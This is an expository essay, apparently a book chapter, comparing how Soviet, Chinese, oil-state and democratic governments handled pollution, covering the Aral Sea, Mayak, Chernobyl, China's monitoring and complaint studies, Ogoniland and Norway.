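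Moscow set cotton targets for the republics, and local officials' careers depended on meeting them. In the 1980s, investigators found that Uzbek officials had been reporting nonexistent cotton for years. The government therefore did not know how much cotton it was getting in exchange for the loss of the Aral Sea.

Farms generally paid nothing for irrigation water, so a manager who spent money and labour lining a leaking canal did not reduce the farm's water costs. In the early 1980s, only about 60 percent of the water taken for irrigation in the Aral basin was used productively in the fields, the lowest share of any Soviet region. The government began to limit water use in 1982, and average withdrawals per hectare fell by about a quarter between 1980 and 1987. But the irrigated area grew by 17 percent over the same period, and Micklin thinks that total consumption hardly changed. The savings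 did not increase the flow to the sea because nobody had reserved any of the water for it.

Fishing families could complain to local officials, but those officials answered to the same party that had set the cotton targets. The families could not vote out the planners or take them to court, and newspapers could not campaign for the families unless the party allowed it.

Free elections alone might not have saved the Aral Sea, however. Nearly 40 million people lived in the wider region, and irrigated land produced over 90 percent of the Aral basin's harvest. A government that needed a majority could easily have favored the farms over the fishing ports.

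California faced similar choices in a democracy. Los Angeles began diverting the Owens River in 1913, and Owens Lake was dry by the late 1920s. Owens Valley had far fewer voters than the city, and its residents breathed dust from the lakebed for decades. In 1941 the city began diverting streams from Mono Lake, which lost about half its volume. This time campaigners sued, and in 1983 the state's Supreme Court ruled that California had to consider the public interest in the lake. Regulators restricted the diversions in 1994. Mono Lake was much easier to protect than the Aral, since far fewer livelihoods depended on the diverted water. But its defenders could also win in court without persuading a majority, and people living by the Aral had no such option.

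### Strict limits and dirty cities

The Soviet Union had many environmental rules. In 1951 it became one of the first countries to set national limits for air pollutants, and many of its limits were stricter than those Western countries adopted later. Yet official figures from the late 1980s listed roughly a hundred cities where pollution had at times exceeded a legal limit tenfold, which shows how little the limits constrained factories. Because the limits were so strict, the air in these cities was not necessarily ten times worse than in a Western city that just met its own standard.

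Nickel and copper smelters in Norilsk, an Arctic city that Stalin's government built with prison labour, emitted around 2 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. Fines did little to discourage state-owned factories because they moved money from one part of the state to another, whereas a manager who missed a production target could lose a bonus or a job.

Soviet rivers had similar problems. In 1986, according to Rozengurt and colleagues, factories released 15 cubic kilometres of toxic waste water into rivers in the European part of the country, and towns released another 6.5 cubic kilometres of raw sewage. The researchers assume that each cubic kilometre of sewage contaminates 60 cubic kilometres of clean water. On that basis, the sewage alone could have contaminated 390 cubic kilometres, more than the Volga carries in a year.

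Rozengurt and colleagues estimated that the Soviet government's direct and indirect spending on protecting and restoring the environment was 1.4 to 2 percent of national income between 1975 and 1987. This was roughly similar to the share in many Western countries, though countries count this spending differently. But a ministry could spend its budget on a treatment plant and get credit for building it even if the plant worked badly, and the people who drank the water had little chance to report the problem publicly.

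### Kyshtym and the uses of secrecy

On 29 September 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a secret plutonium plant in the Ural Mountains. Its cooling system had failed, and the waste had dried out and overheated. Mayak and its closed city didn't appear on public maps, so the accident was named after Kyshtym, the nearest town. About nine-tenths of the radioactive material fell close to the tank. The rest drifted over an area with 217 settlements and about 270,000 people.

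The authorities moved about 1,100 people out of the three nearest villages within two weeks, and over the next two years evacuated most of the others they considered at risk. In *Medical Consequences of the Radiation Accident in the Southern Urals in 1957*, Soviet scientists later estimated a maximum dose of 52 centisieverts among 1,150 people (Buldakov, Demin and colleagues, 1990). This is more than 200 times what people typically receive from natural sources in a year. Another 9,500 people received an estimated 2.3 to 12 centisieverts.

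The explosion at Mayak caused no immediate casualties, according to a report from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Later studies found more cancer among people who had received higher radiation doses, but nobody can say exactly how many people the accident killed.

The authorities didn't tell the evacuees why they had to leave. They closed the most contaminated land, but people kept using some of it because they had no clean pasture and no official information about the radiation. The government knew far more about the harm than the people exposed to it, and its secrecy kept those people from protecting themselves.

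Mayak contaminated the Techa River by dumping waste into it in the late 1940s and early 1950s. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* reports that 23,500 people lived in 41 villages downstream in 1950. The authorities eventually evacuated about 20 of the villages.

Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, gave the first detailed public account of the Kyshtym accident in 1976. Western nuclear experts ridiculed it. The CIA had known of an accident since 1959 but had kept it secret, possibly to protect the American nuclear industry. The Soviet government didn't acknowledge the explosion until 1989.

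Secrecy also covered ordinary pollution. In 1978 a Russian émigré press in West Germany published *The Destruction of Nature in the Soviet Union* by "Boris Komarov", the pseudonym of Ze'ev Wolfson, who had gathered unpublished information while living in the Soviet Union. The book reached foreign readers and some Soviet dissidents, but Soviet newspapers couldn't review it and officials didn't have to answer it. The government had also stopped publishing infant mortality figures in the mid-1970s, after the rate began to rise. Parents in Karakalpakstan who knew that babies around them were dying therefore couldn't find out that the rate was unusual.

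### From Chernobyl to open protest

After a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986, the government at first kept the accident secret, much as it had with Kyshtym. It didn't evacuate Pripyat, the city beside the plant, until the next day. It announced the accident only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Foreign monitoring helped reveal contamination that the government hadn't disclosed, much as the US embassy's air readings later did in Beijing. Kyiv still held its May Day parade, and Soviet newspapers didn't print detailed maps of the contamination until 1989.

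By then the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev was allowing much more public criticism under a policy called glasnost, or openness. *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals* (Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl, 2025) links the release of data on Mayak to this change and to the international research that followed Chernobyl. Newspapers began to report on the Aral, and residents collected evidence themselves. In 1989 an amateur film about the industrial city of Mariupol presented pollution data that the Lviv Center's *Ecocide and Ecological Revolution in the Late 1980s* describes as shocking. The film called on workers to press company managers and proposed limiting further industrial growth in the city.

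The best-known environmental victory of the period came early in glasnost. Planners had designed a canal about 2,500 kilometres long to bring 27 cubic kilometres of water a year from Siberian rivers to Central Asia. Scientists and Russian nationalist writers had attacked the project since the 1970s, predicting ecological and cultural damage in the north. The government cancelled it in August 1986. Micklin also cites cost, since Gorbachev and his advisers thought local measures would supply water more cheaply. The critics may have made the project easier to cancel, but its cancellation is weak evidence that public opinion could overrule the leadership.

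The cancellation was also bad news for many people near the Aral. Central Asian officials had strongly supported the canal, and Micklin thought saving the sea might require it. Russian writers who wanted to protect northern rivers had better access to the national press than Central Asian fishing families did. By 1988 scientists and journalists from the Aral region were publishing demands for help, but the government had done little beyond starting a drain that would take years to finish.

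Later protests had clearer results. After a newspaper article in 1986 criticised a planned hydroelectric dam on the Daugava River in Latvia, tens of thousands of people wrote or signed letters against it, and the government abandoned the dam the next year. Estonians stopped plans for new phosphorite mines. In October 1987 several thousand people marched in Yerevan, the capital of Armenia, against the Nairit chemical plant and a nearby nuclear power station. The authorities shut both in 1989, although a devastating earthquake in December 1988 had given them another reason to close the reactors.

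Protesters even forced the military to stop nuclear testing at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had been exploding nuclear weapons since 1949. In February 1989 the Kazakh poet Olzhas Suleimenov used a television appearance to call for a campaign against the tests, and it drew mass support. The army carried out its last test there that October, and Kazakhstan's president closed the site in August 1991.

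Many of these campaigns were about national independence as well as the environment. Jane Dawson argues in *Eco-Nationalism* (1996) that the movement against nuclear power gave people in several republics a relatively safe way to oppose rule from Moscow. Events after independence support her argument. Lithuanians had formed a human chain around the Ignalina nuclear plant in 1988, but independent Lithuania kept the plant running until 2009 and closed it because the European Union required it. Armenia restarted one of its reactors in 1995, after severe electricity shortages. The earlier fears could still have been sincere, since people may reasonably accept a risk to heat their own homes that they would reject if a distant government imposed it.

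### The dispute over "ecocide"

In the 1980s, Soviet journalists applied the word "ecocide" to their own country, a term Western writers had used for the US military's destruction of vegetation in Vietnam. In *Ecocide in the USSR* (1992), the demographer Murray Feshbach and the journalist Alfred Friendly Jr. described poisoned land, water and air, and linked them to the population's poor health. They suggested that historians might one day conclude that ecocide had caused the Soviet system to collapse.

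The evidence that pollution harmed health is weaker than the evidence of the pollution itself. Life expectancy for men in Russia rose by about three years between 1984 and 1987, when Gorbachev's government restricted the sale of alcohol, and later fell again. Pollution didn't change nearly enough in those years to explain the rise. Alcohol probably had a much larger effect on national death rates than dirty air or water, although pollution may have been the main danger in places such as the villages on the Techa River.

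Some historians also reject the view that the Soviet state simply waged war on nature. Andy Bruno's *The Nature of Soviet Power* (2016), a history of mining, smelting and other industries on the Arctic Kola Peninsula, finds that Soviet development had much in common with industrialisation in capitalist countries. Stephen Brain's *Song of the Forest* (2011) goes further, arguing that Stalin's government had a genuine environmental policy for forests. In 1936 the government created an agency to protect forests along major rivers and banned most logging in broad belts beside those rivers. By the late 1940s it was protecting an enormous area of forest.

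Brain's account is good evidence that a ruler can protect a commons without representing anyone. The government valued these forests because they steadied the flow of rivers it needed for shipping, farms and hydroelectric power. This is the kind of protection to expect from a ruler with a large stake in the country's output. The protection was also easy to remove. After Stalin died in 1953, his successors quickly abolished the forestry ministry, and the logging industry regained much of its influence.

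Nature reserves had no such economic value, and their history is less encouraging. *A Little Corner of Freedom* (Weiner, 1999) describes how scientists kept some independence in nature-protection societies under Stalin and used them to defend the reserves. Officials seem to have tolerated these societies partly because they considered them harmless. In 1951 the government abolished 88 of its 128 reserves and cut their total area by almost 90 percent. The scientists could not stop the cuts, but they survived and later helped to restore some of the reserves. Civil society groups that are tolerated because they are weak can preserve knowledge, but they are unlikely to prevail when the government wants the land.

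### Testing the rival explanations

Central planning, rather than a lack of political representation, could explain much of the damage. If managers earn bonuses for output and pay little or nothing for water, they will waste it even in a democracy. The two explanations are hard to separate because the Soviet Union was both a planned economy and a dictatorship.

A comparison of East and West Germany has the same problem, but the size of the gap is informative. In the late 1980s, East Germany emitted about 300 kilograms of sulphur dioxide per person each year and West Germany about 16. East Germany relied on high-sulphur brown coal, but West Germany had also cut its emissions sharply, from around 50 kilograms per person in 1980, after a 1983 rule required large power plants to clean their exhaust gases. The West German public was alarmed about dying forests at the time, and the Green Party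 had just entered parliament. East Germany had made its environmental data secret in 1982. West Germany's wealth and market economy also made the clean-up easier, so politics can't account for the whole difference.

Brazil's military dictatorship produced severe pollution without Soviet-style planning. Under military rule, Cubatão, an industrial city near São Paulo, became known as the Valley of Death because of the smoke from its steelworks, refinery and chemical plants. The state government began a serious clean-up in 1983, soon after São Paulo's voters directly elected a governor for the first time in two decades. Several of the worst polluters were state-owned, but their managers did not work under a plan like the Soviet one. One city can't establish a general rule, and the smoke had become a national embarrassment by then, which may also have prompted the clean-up. Still, the timing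 fits the view that representation matters under other economic systems too.

Heavy industry and cheap energy clearly raised Soviet emissions. In the late 1980s, the Soviet Union emitted about four-fifths as much carbon dioxide as the United States, from an economy estimated at about a third to half the size. It therefore emitted between 1.6 and 2.4 times as much per unit of output. Soviet emissions per person were lower, at about 14 tonnes compared with 20, partly because Soviet citizens were poorer, drove less and lived in smaller homes. This part of the difference is not evidence that the Soviet political system protected the climate.

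Military priorities made some of the worst damage more likely. Rozengurt and colleagues report that the dams of the late 1940s and 1950s were intended mainly to power regions with arms industries, while thousands of villages and small towns had to rely on diesel generators. In the 1960s, the government built a pulp mill on Lake Baikal, partly to supply strong cord for aircraft tyres, despite unusually public objections from scientists and writers. The Soviet military also tested biological weapons on an island in the Aral Sea.

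But the United States also put weapons ahead of the people living near its plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington. Kate Brown's *Plutopia* (2013) compares Hanford with Mayak and finds that both contaminated their surroundings and concealed it. In 1949 Hanford deliberately released a cloud of radioactive iodine in a military experiment. People living downwind could vote for Congress, but most learned about the releases only in 1986, when public pressure led the government to declassify thousands of documents. The public in both countries lacked knowledge of the harm, which is one of the four conditions for protecting a commons. American residents had a better chance of obtaining that knowledge and could then sue.

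Glasnost is the best available test within the Soviet Union of how representation affects environmental outcomes. Between 1986 and 1990, the country kept most of its factories, its low energy prices and much of its planning system. The main change for people near a polluting plant was that they could read about it, march against it and, from 1989, vote for a candidate who opposed it. Projects that the government had defended for years then stopped within months, which suggests that the lack of representation had helped to keep them going. The test is imperfect because the central government was also running out of money and authority, and a weak government may give in to almost any large crowd.

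### What changed after 1991

Russia's move to a market economy did little to make production cleaner in the 1990s, which suggests that planning was not the main cause of the pollution. The economy shrank by about 40 percent between 1990 and 1998, and carbon dioxide emissions fell by about the same proportion, so emissions per unit of output hardly changed. The air improved in many cities because factories stood idle, not because new owners or newly enfranchised voters had made them much cleaner. During the collapse, people had more urgent worries than pollution, and few companies could afford new equipment.

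Some polluting plants outlasted both Soviet central planning and the protests against them. A private company took over the Norilsk smelters in the 1990s, and two decades later they still emitted close to 2 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. The government promised in 1987 to convert the Baikal mill to cleaner production, but the mill made pulp until 2013. In Yerevan, the Nairit plant reopened after independence because Armenia needed the income. China, by contrast, kept one-party rule and later cut much of its urban air pollution while its economy was still growing.

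The new states of Central Asia kept draining the Aral Sea. It lost slightly more of its area after 1989 than before, although most of the volume had already gone. Some of this later shrinkage would have happened anyway, since a lake takes decades to adjust to a smaller inflow. But the irrigated area in the basin also grew, from about 7.6 million hectares in 1987 to 8.2 million by 2010. Uzbekistan kept compulsory cotton quotas until 2020 and never became a democracy, so it's impossible to tell from its record whether the quotas or the lack of democracy mattered more.

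Openness about the damage could also be reversed. Bartrem and colleagues report that Uzbek authorities discouraged foreign research on health in Karakalpakstan around 2005, and such studies became rare. In the Urals, American and Russian scientists spent almost 30 years studying the people whom Mayak had exposed to radiation. According to Rühm and colleagues, the US Department of Energy ended its support after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, leaving the researchers to finish and publish the work they already had.

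The northern part of the Aral has partly recovered. Local authorities in Kazakhstan built an earthen dike in 1992 to hold in water from the Syr Darya, and rebuilt it several times before a storm destroyed it in 1999. The national government and the World Bank then paid for a proper dam, completed in 2005. The dam and related work along the river cost about $86 million. Micklin and colleagues report that the water became fresh enough for native fish to return, and that the annual catch rose from 695 tonnes in 2005 to 6,000 tonnes in 2016. Kazakhstan wasn't a democracy either, but its government decided that this part of the sea was worth saving. The dam holds back water that would otherwise flow south, where the rest of the sea is still too salty for the native fish.

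## Autocracies compared: China and the oil states

Kazakhstan's rulers saved the northern Aral Sea without having to win a free election. Some writers go further and argue that authoritarian governments can protect the environment better than democracies because they can impose burdens that voters would reject. Their main example is China, where the air has become much cleaner since 2013. But the rulers of many oil-rich countries, who are just as free from electoral pressure, have tolerated severe pollution. China's leaders need their people's work, taxes and cooperation far more than rulers with large oil incomes do, and this may matter more than the lack of elections.

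### The case for authoritarian rule

In *An Inquiry into the Human Prospect* (1974), the economist Robert Heilbroner argued that population growth and environmental limits would force societies to restrain their industries. He doubted that people would accept the sacrifices for later generations, and reluctantly concluded that perhaps only governments able to command obedience could impose them. The political scientist William Ophuls took a similar view in *Ecology and the Politics of Scarcity* (1977). He thought liberal democracy had depended on abundance. Once resources ran short, he argued, unrestricted use would ruin them, so people would have to accept a stronger government guided by ecological experts.

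Heilbroner and Ophuls had few real examples to point to, but later writers could point to China. In 2010 the political scientist Mark Beeson predicted that environmental problems would make authoritarian rule more common in East Asia. He suggested, without enthusiasm, that such governments might cope better than some of the region's democracies. In *Coming to Terms with the Authoritarian Alternative* (2017), he pointed out that China had invested more in renewable energy than any other country but was also one of the largest polluters. China's approach, in which officials give the public little say and restrict people's freedom in order to protect the environment, is called authoritarian environmentalism.

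The main attraction of environmental authoritarianism is speed. *アジアの環境権威主義* (2021), a Japanese book chapter on the subject in Asia, lists six major environmental and energy laws that China revised in quick succession from 2014, followed by a new pollution tax in 2018. A government that can suppress opposition may also be able to carry out such laws quickly. If a coal plant does $20 million of damage a year, closing it immediately instead of after five years of hearings and lawsuits prevents $100 million of damage.

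Mittiga (2021), in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, asks when authoritarian power would be legitimate and leaves open whether it works. In his account, a government has "foundational" legitimacy if it can keep its citizens safe, now and in the future. It has "contingent" legitimacy if it uses its power in ways people find acceptable, which today usually means respecting democracy and individual rights. A government can normally have both. When they conflict in an emergency, Mittiga thinks safety comes first, because neither democracy nor rights can last long without it. Many democracies accepted this when they restricted movement during the COVID-19 pandemic. If democratic procedures prevented an adequate response to climate change, a government might similarly be justified in limiting meat-eating or censoring climate disinformation.

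Mittiga means this as a warning to act before such measures become necessary. He suggests emergency powers should be necessary, proportionate and reasonably likely to succeed. He also argues that China's climate policy can't by itself make its government legitimate, at least while it is still possible to keep democratic institutions.

Mittiga's argument is weak because authoritarian power may not pass Mittiga's own tests. If it doesn't reduce emissions faster, it is neither necessary nor likely to succeed, and Lindvall and Karlsson's review found no study in which autocracies had better climate policies. The political scientist Bruce Gilley concluded in a 2012 study of China's climate policy that authoritarian environmentalism was better at producing policies than results. A ruler who takes emergency powers to protect the climate can also use them for other purposes, and citizens may have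 no way to take them back.

ZNetwork's *Eco-authoritarianism or real upgraded democracy*, a direct reply to Mittiga, argues that Western states have failed on climate change because they aren't properly democratic. This may be true of some policies that industry lobbyists have blocked, but it fits less well with Washington State, where voters themselves rejected carbon taxes. *Confronting Our Common Enemy* (2025), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, takes the more cautious view that democracies may do better on average, but that industries with an interest in carbon can capture either kind of government, including an autocracy, where the state may own the coal company.

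### China's campaign for cleaner air

In September 2013, after severe smog that January, the Chinese government adopted a national plan to clean the air. Beijing had to reduce its average concentration of fine particles to about 60 micrograms per cubic metre by 2017, and the surrounding region had to cut its own by a quarter. According to official figures, Beijing's average fell from 89.5 micrograms in 2013 to 58 in 2017, 30.5 in 2024 and 27 in 2025. The 2025 level is still more than five times the World Health Organization's recommended limit of 5 micrograms.

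Satellite estimates support the official trend. The Air Quality Life Index, a University of Chicago project, found that fine-particle pollution across China fell by about 41 percent between 2013 and 2022. The United States took decades to make a similar percentage cut after 1970. But China could install filters and other equipment that richer countries had already developed, so the comparison exaggerates the advantage of its political system.

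The central government divided the national goal into targets for provinces and cities, and officials who missed them put their careers at risk. A target can therefore give a mayor who needs promotion a reason to clean the air, even though the mayor doesn't need residents' votes. But the mayor still answers to superiors in the Communist Party, who know about the city mainly from the numbers it reports.

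Officials can meet a target in ways that harm residents. In 2017 the authorities ordered millions of households in northern China to replace coal heating with gas or electricity. Gas ran short that winter, and some homes and schools had no heating. In one county in Hebei province, pupils took lessons outside in the sun. The environment ministry then let places that hadn't finished the conversion go back to burning coal. Consulting the public first would have slowed the policy, but it might also have revealed that there wouldn't be enough gas for the new boilers.

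### False readings and automatic monitors

Officials whose careers depend on pollution readings can improve their prospects by cleaning the air or by changing the readings. Dialogue Earth's *Official air pollution data in Beijing still failing the public* describes suspicious figures from the official station nearest the US embassy. The station's readings for PM10, which covers all particles smaller than 10 micrometres, were often lower than readings from the same location for particles smaller than 2.5 micrometres. This should be impossible because PM10 includes the smaller particles, though differences between monitors could account for some of the gap.

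China later installed automatic monitors so that local officials would no longer control the readings. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings just before and after the day each city's monitoring became automatic, using data from 654 stations in 123 cities (American Economic Association, *Automating air pollution monitoring*, 2022). The air is unlikely to get much dirtier on the day a new monitor starts working, so a sudden jump in the readings would suggest that the old figures had been too low.

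Reported PM₁₀ rose by 35 percent as soon as China automated its air monitoring, and it stayed higher. Satellites showed no matching change in the air, according to the University of Chicago's *Reported PM₁₀ Concentrations Before and After Automation*. The paper also finds that poorer and more polluted cities had underreported the most. Their residents had therefore received the most misleading information about air quality.

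Manipulation on this scale can hide a real improvement as well as a failure. Suppose a city's true PM10 level is 135 but officials report 100. If the true level falls by a fifth after monitoring is automated, to 108, the official record shows pollution rising by 8 percent. Anyone who compares Chinese readings from before and after automation needs to correct for the earlier underreporting or use satellite data.

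Accurate readings also help people protect themselves. Greenstone and colleagues found that online searches for face masks and air filters increased after automation. In *From Fog to Smog* (2024), the economist Panle Jia Barwick and colleagues used the different dates on which cities joined the disclosure programme to study its overall effects. Once people could see real-time readings, they shopped less on polluted days and became willing to pay more for homes in cleaner areas. They estimated that the health benefits exceeded the cost of the programme and of these precautions by an order of magnitude.

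These benefits came from avoiding dirty air, so they would have occurred even if no factory had become cleaner. They also depended on people being able to avoid it. An office worker can stay indoors on a bad day and buy a filter, but a street cleaner has to work outside. If richer families move to cleaner districts, the people with the most influence may suffer less from the remaining pollution.

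Automated monitoring made cheating harder but did not end it. In 2016, environmental officials in the city of Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into monitors to filter the air before it reached the sensors, and a court convicted them the following year. Other officials could improve their readings legally by cleaning the air near the monitors first. HKUST's *Public Policy Bulletin* (2025) describes a study that found that, after automation, pollution was 3.2 percent lower within 3 kilometres of a monitor than in unmonitored areas. Before automation, pollution trends in the two areas had shown no such difference. The effect on citywide pollution was small and statistically insignificant.

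Automated monitoring doesn't seem to account for much of the fall in pollution since 2013. National targets, the closure of old coal boilers and new equipment at power plants and steelworks probably did far more. The monitors mainly let the central government and the public see whether these measures were working.

### Rivers cleaned upstream of the monitor

China built water-monitoring stations along its main rivers in the 1990s, mostly for scientific purposes. In 2003, amid growing unrest over polluted water, the government began to use the stations' readings in deciding which local officials to promote. A station can detect only the pollution that flows past it, so officials had a reason to control factories just upstream but little reason to control those just downstream.

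He, Wang and Zhang, in *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (2020), used this difference to measure the effects of regulation between 2000 and 2007. They compared factories on either side of a station because these should otherwise have been similar. Factories just upstream discharged at least 57 percent less pollution than those just downstream, measured by chemical oxygen demand, which, like biochemical oxygen demand, reflects how much oxygen the waste uses up. They were also 24 percent less productive, because they had spent money on equipment that cleaned their waste but produced nothing to sell.

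Several details suggest that officials' ambitions caused the gap. It appeared only after 2003 and mainly in cities whose leaders still had a chance of promotion. The extra control extended only a few kilometres upstream, since pollution from further away had mostly dispersed before it reached the station. The gap was also larger at automatic stations, and He and colleagues infer from this that officials with older stations had sometimes altered the readings instead of controlling the factories.

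National water quality improved by more than 0.6 of a grade on a six-grade scale between 2002 and 2007. That average came only from monitoring stations, so it probably overstates the improvement elsewhere on the rivers. Total industrial discharges also began to fall after 2003, which suggests at least some of the progress was real. But a village just downstream of a monitor could have much dirtier water than neighbouring villages upstream, and the difference would not hurt local officials' chances of promotion.

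These Chinese officials neglected water that the central government didn't measure. China also has the border problem seen in Brazil, where mayors neglected people downstream who couldn't vote in their county. A 2016 study cited by He and colleagues found that provinces allowed more water-polluting industry in their counties furthest downstream, where the waste soon flowed into another province.

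Targets also direct effort towards the pollutants they cover. *The Consequences of Spatially Differentiated Water Pollution Regulation in China* (Chen, Kahn and colleagues) examines efforts to clean up the Yangtze. Stricter rules in some areas pushed polluting industry upstream, where its waste could harm more people as it flowed down the river. Because the targets covered chemical oxygen demand, officials had little reason to pay for controlling more harmful pollutants such as petroleum. Voters can also overlook a pollutant they can't see, but in a freer country a journalist or lawyer can draw attention to it even if the government has set no target.

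### When officials listen to complaints

The central government can also learn about pollution from the public, and it encourages certain kinds of complaint. Its environmental hotline and website received almost 1.9 million complaints between 2017 and 2019. *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with public and private complaints that shows what makes local officials act on them.

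China continuously monitors about 24,600 large industrial plants and publishes their hourly emissions. These plants produce more than 75 percent of the country's industrial emissions, and over a third of them exceeded an emissions limit in 2019. Most large plants already had the equipment to comply but sometimes switched it off to save energy. Regulators could already see the violations, so they learned from a complaint only that someone else had noticed and objected.

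Between May and December 2020, Buntaine and colleagues randomly assigned each plant to one of three groups. When a plant in the first group broke a pollution limit, the researchers did nothing. For the second group, volunteers complained privately to the regulator or the company. For the third, volunteers posted a similar complaint on Weibo, a Chinese social media site, and tagged the local regulator. Compared with the first group, public complaints reduced violations by about 60 percent and private ones by only about 24 percent. Private complaints had no clear effect on the concentrations of pollutants that plants released.

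Buntaine and colleagues paid a company to add about ten "likes" and shares to half of the public posts, which otherwise averaged fewer than one. This raised officials' reply rate from about 15 to 22 percent and increased documented inspections or audits by more than 60 percent. In private messages, threatening to tell higher officials or a newspaper had no detectable effect.

Interviews with regulators support the view that officials feared unrest. Local leaders usually wanted lenient enforcement, but protests over pollution could end a career. Consumer-goods makers didn't respond more strongly than other firms, so firms' worry about their brands probably doesn't explain the result. But ten likes are a very weak sign of a coming protest, and some officials may have disliked public embarrassment.

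Regulators might also have moved inspectors from other plants to the ones that drew complaints. To test for this, Buntaine and colleagues complained about nearly all plants in some cities and fewer in others. Plants that drew no complaints didn't commit significantly more violations in the cities where more plants drew them. The air in those cities had about 3.5 percent less sulphur dioxide, although this result is significant only by a weak standard.

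Chinese officials had reason to fear protests. Xiang and Lo (2024), in *Authoritarian environmentalism 2.0*, cite a Chinese Academy of Social Sciences report which found that pollution contributed to half of the "mass incidents" with more than 10,000 participants between 2000 and 2013. People could protest against a chemical plant even though they couldn't vote against it, and local officials knew that their superiors would blame them for the protests.

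The volunteers in the experiment, however, used channels approved by the central government to ask local officials to enforce its existing rules. The result doesn't show that complaints about national policy would work as well. In 2015 the journalist Chai Jing released *Under the Dome*, a documentary that blamed China's smog on weak enforcement and powerful state-owned energy companies. It attracted more than 100 million views within days, and then the authorities had it removed from Chinese websites.

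### What China left polluted

The government acted most forcefully on smog. People in the capital could see and smell it, the country's leaders breathed much of the same air, and it was harming the government's reputation at home. The government has given less attention to harms without these features.

A national survey of China's soil found that about 19 percent of farmland samples exceeded the government's pollution limits, often because of heavy metals such as cadmium. The environment ministry at first refused to release the results, calling them a state secret, and published only a summary in 2014. People can't see cadmium in their rice, and cleaning a field costs far more than fitting a filter to a chimney. Ground-level ozone, which is also invisible and irritates the lungs, was higher in Chinese cities in 2024 than in 2015, partly because it is harder to control than soot.

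China's carbon dioxide emissions rose by about a fifth between 2013 and 2023 and have been roughly flat since. In 2024 the country installed more than half of the world's new solar capacity, but it also started building more coal power than in any year since 2015. China has reasons besides the climate to build solar panels, including exports and less dependence on imported fuel. Solar panels built for these reasons still benefit the climate, but the government has no such reasons to close a coal plant that a province relies on for electricity.

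Some projects that supply one group with clean resources have harmed another. The South–North Water Transfer Project carries water from the Yangtze basin to the dry north, including Beijing. *Modernisation, Authoritarianism, and the Environment* describes it as a technocratic scheme that does serious social, economic and environmental harm. Raising one reservoir for the project displaced more than 300,000 people. A democracy might have built the canal too, as California's history suggests, but the people who lost their homes would probably have had a better chance to delay it or bargain for more compensation.

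### The rentier-state argument

A rentier state gets most of its revenue from resources such as oil, so it needs little tax from its citizens. The economist Hossein Mahdavy developed the idea in a 1970 essay on Iran. Citizens of such a state lose a bargaining tool, because the government doesn't need the taxes they could threaten to withhold.

The political scientist Michael Ross tested the argument in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he adjusted for income and other differences. Ross found support for several explanations: oil governments taxed less and spent more on patronage, they spent more on their security forces, and oil wealth brought less of the education and specialised work that help people organise.

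Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the claim that oil makes countries less democratic in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Many oil countries were poor autocracies long before anyone found oil there, so comparing them with rich democracies may make oil look like the cause of problems that predate it. Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries for many decades, in some cases from before their first oil production. They found no general tendency for countries to become less democratic as their resource income grew, and sometimes found the opposite.

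Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil had different effects in different periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit, so oil gave rulers less money. Governments then took over their oil industries. Andersen and Ross reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil hindered transitions to democracy after about 1980. This is a plausible way to reconcile the results, although many other things changed around that time.

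Researchers disagree about whether oil keeps countries undemocratic. Even if Haber and Menaldo are right that it doesn't, oil could still harm the environment, because an autocrat already in power who finds oil then needs the population less. Oil also gives any government a direct interest in polluting. Lindvall and Karlsson find that fossil-fuel extraction tends to weaken democracy, state capacity and climate policy, according to a summary by Climate Change Leadership, a research group at Uppsala University. These are correlations, and a country with cheap oil would probably burn more of it under any government.

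Gas flaring is a better indicator of neglect than total emissions. Companies often burn off the gas that comes up with oil because capturing it costs money, but flaring wastes fuel and pollutes the surrounding air. The World Bank reported in 2025 that nine countries accounted for about three quarters of the world's flaring but less than half of its oil production. They included Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Venezuela and Nigeria, and most of the nine depend heavily on oil income. The United States was also among them, so elections don't guarantee that a government will stop flaring.

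### Oil in Ogoniland and Norway

Shell produced oil in Ogoniland, part of the Niger Delta, from the late 1950s in a joint venture with the Nigerian state. In 2011 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published an assessment of the area, based on more than 200 sites, thousands of soil and water samples and over 5,000 medical records. In one community, Nisisioken Ogale, families were drinking from wells that contained benzene, which causes cancer, at more than 900 times the World Health Organization's guideline. A layer of refined oil 8 centimetres thick floated on the groundwater nearby. UNEP estimated that restoring Ogoniland could take 25 to 30 years.

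The contamination destroyed fishing grounds and farmland, but this barely reduced the military government's revenue, because most of it came from oil and hardly any from Ogoni fishers and farmers. Hundreds of thousands of Ogoni protested in January 1993, and Shell stopped production there that year. Unlike the officials in Buntaine and colleagues' experiment, Nigeria's rulers responded with violence instead of addressing the contamination, and in November 1995 they hanged the writer Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight other Ogoni activists.

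Nigeria has held competitive elections since 1999, but the clean-up of Ogoniland that UNEP recommended didn't formally begin until 2016 and has been slow. The Ogoni make up less than 1 percent of the population, so a president can easily win without their votes. Some Ogoni have had more success in foreign courts. In 2015, after lawyers brought a case in London, Shell agreed to pay £55 million to the community of Bodo for two spills in 2008. The damage comes partly from neglect by the government and oil companies, but UNEP also found serious pollution from oil theft and makeshift refineries, which people often run because they have few other ways to earn a living.

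Norway shows that a country can produce a lot of oil and control the pollution at home. In 1971, two years after the discovery of the country's first large oilfield, a parliamentary committee adopted the principle that companies shouldn't flare usable gas except during short tests. Norway has taxed offshore carbon dioxide emissions since 1991. It saves most of its oil revenue in a fund and limits how much the government may spend from it each year, so ordinary taxes still pay for most public services.

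But Norway had parliamentary government from 1884 and votes for all adults from 1913, more than half a century before it found oil in 1969. It also had capable officials and a strong press. Its record therefore shows that established institutions can withstand oil wealth, but not what oil would have done to Norway under a dictator.

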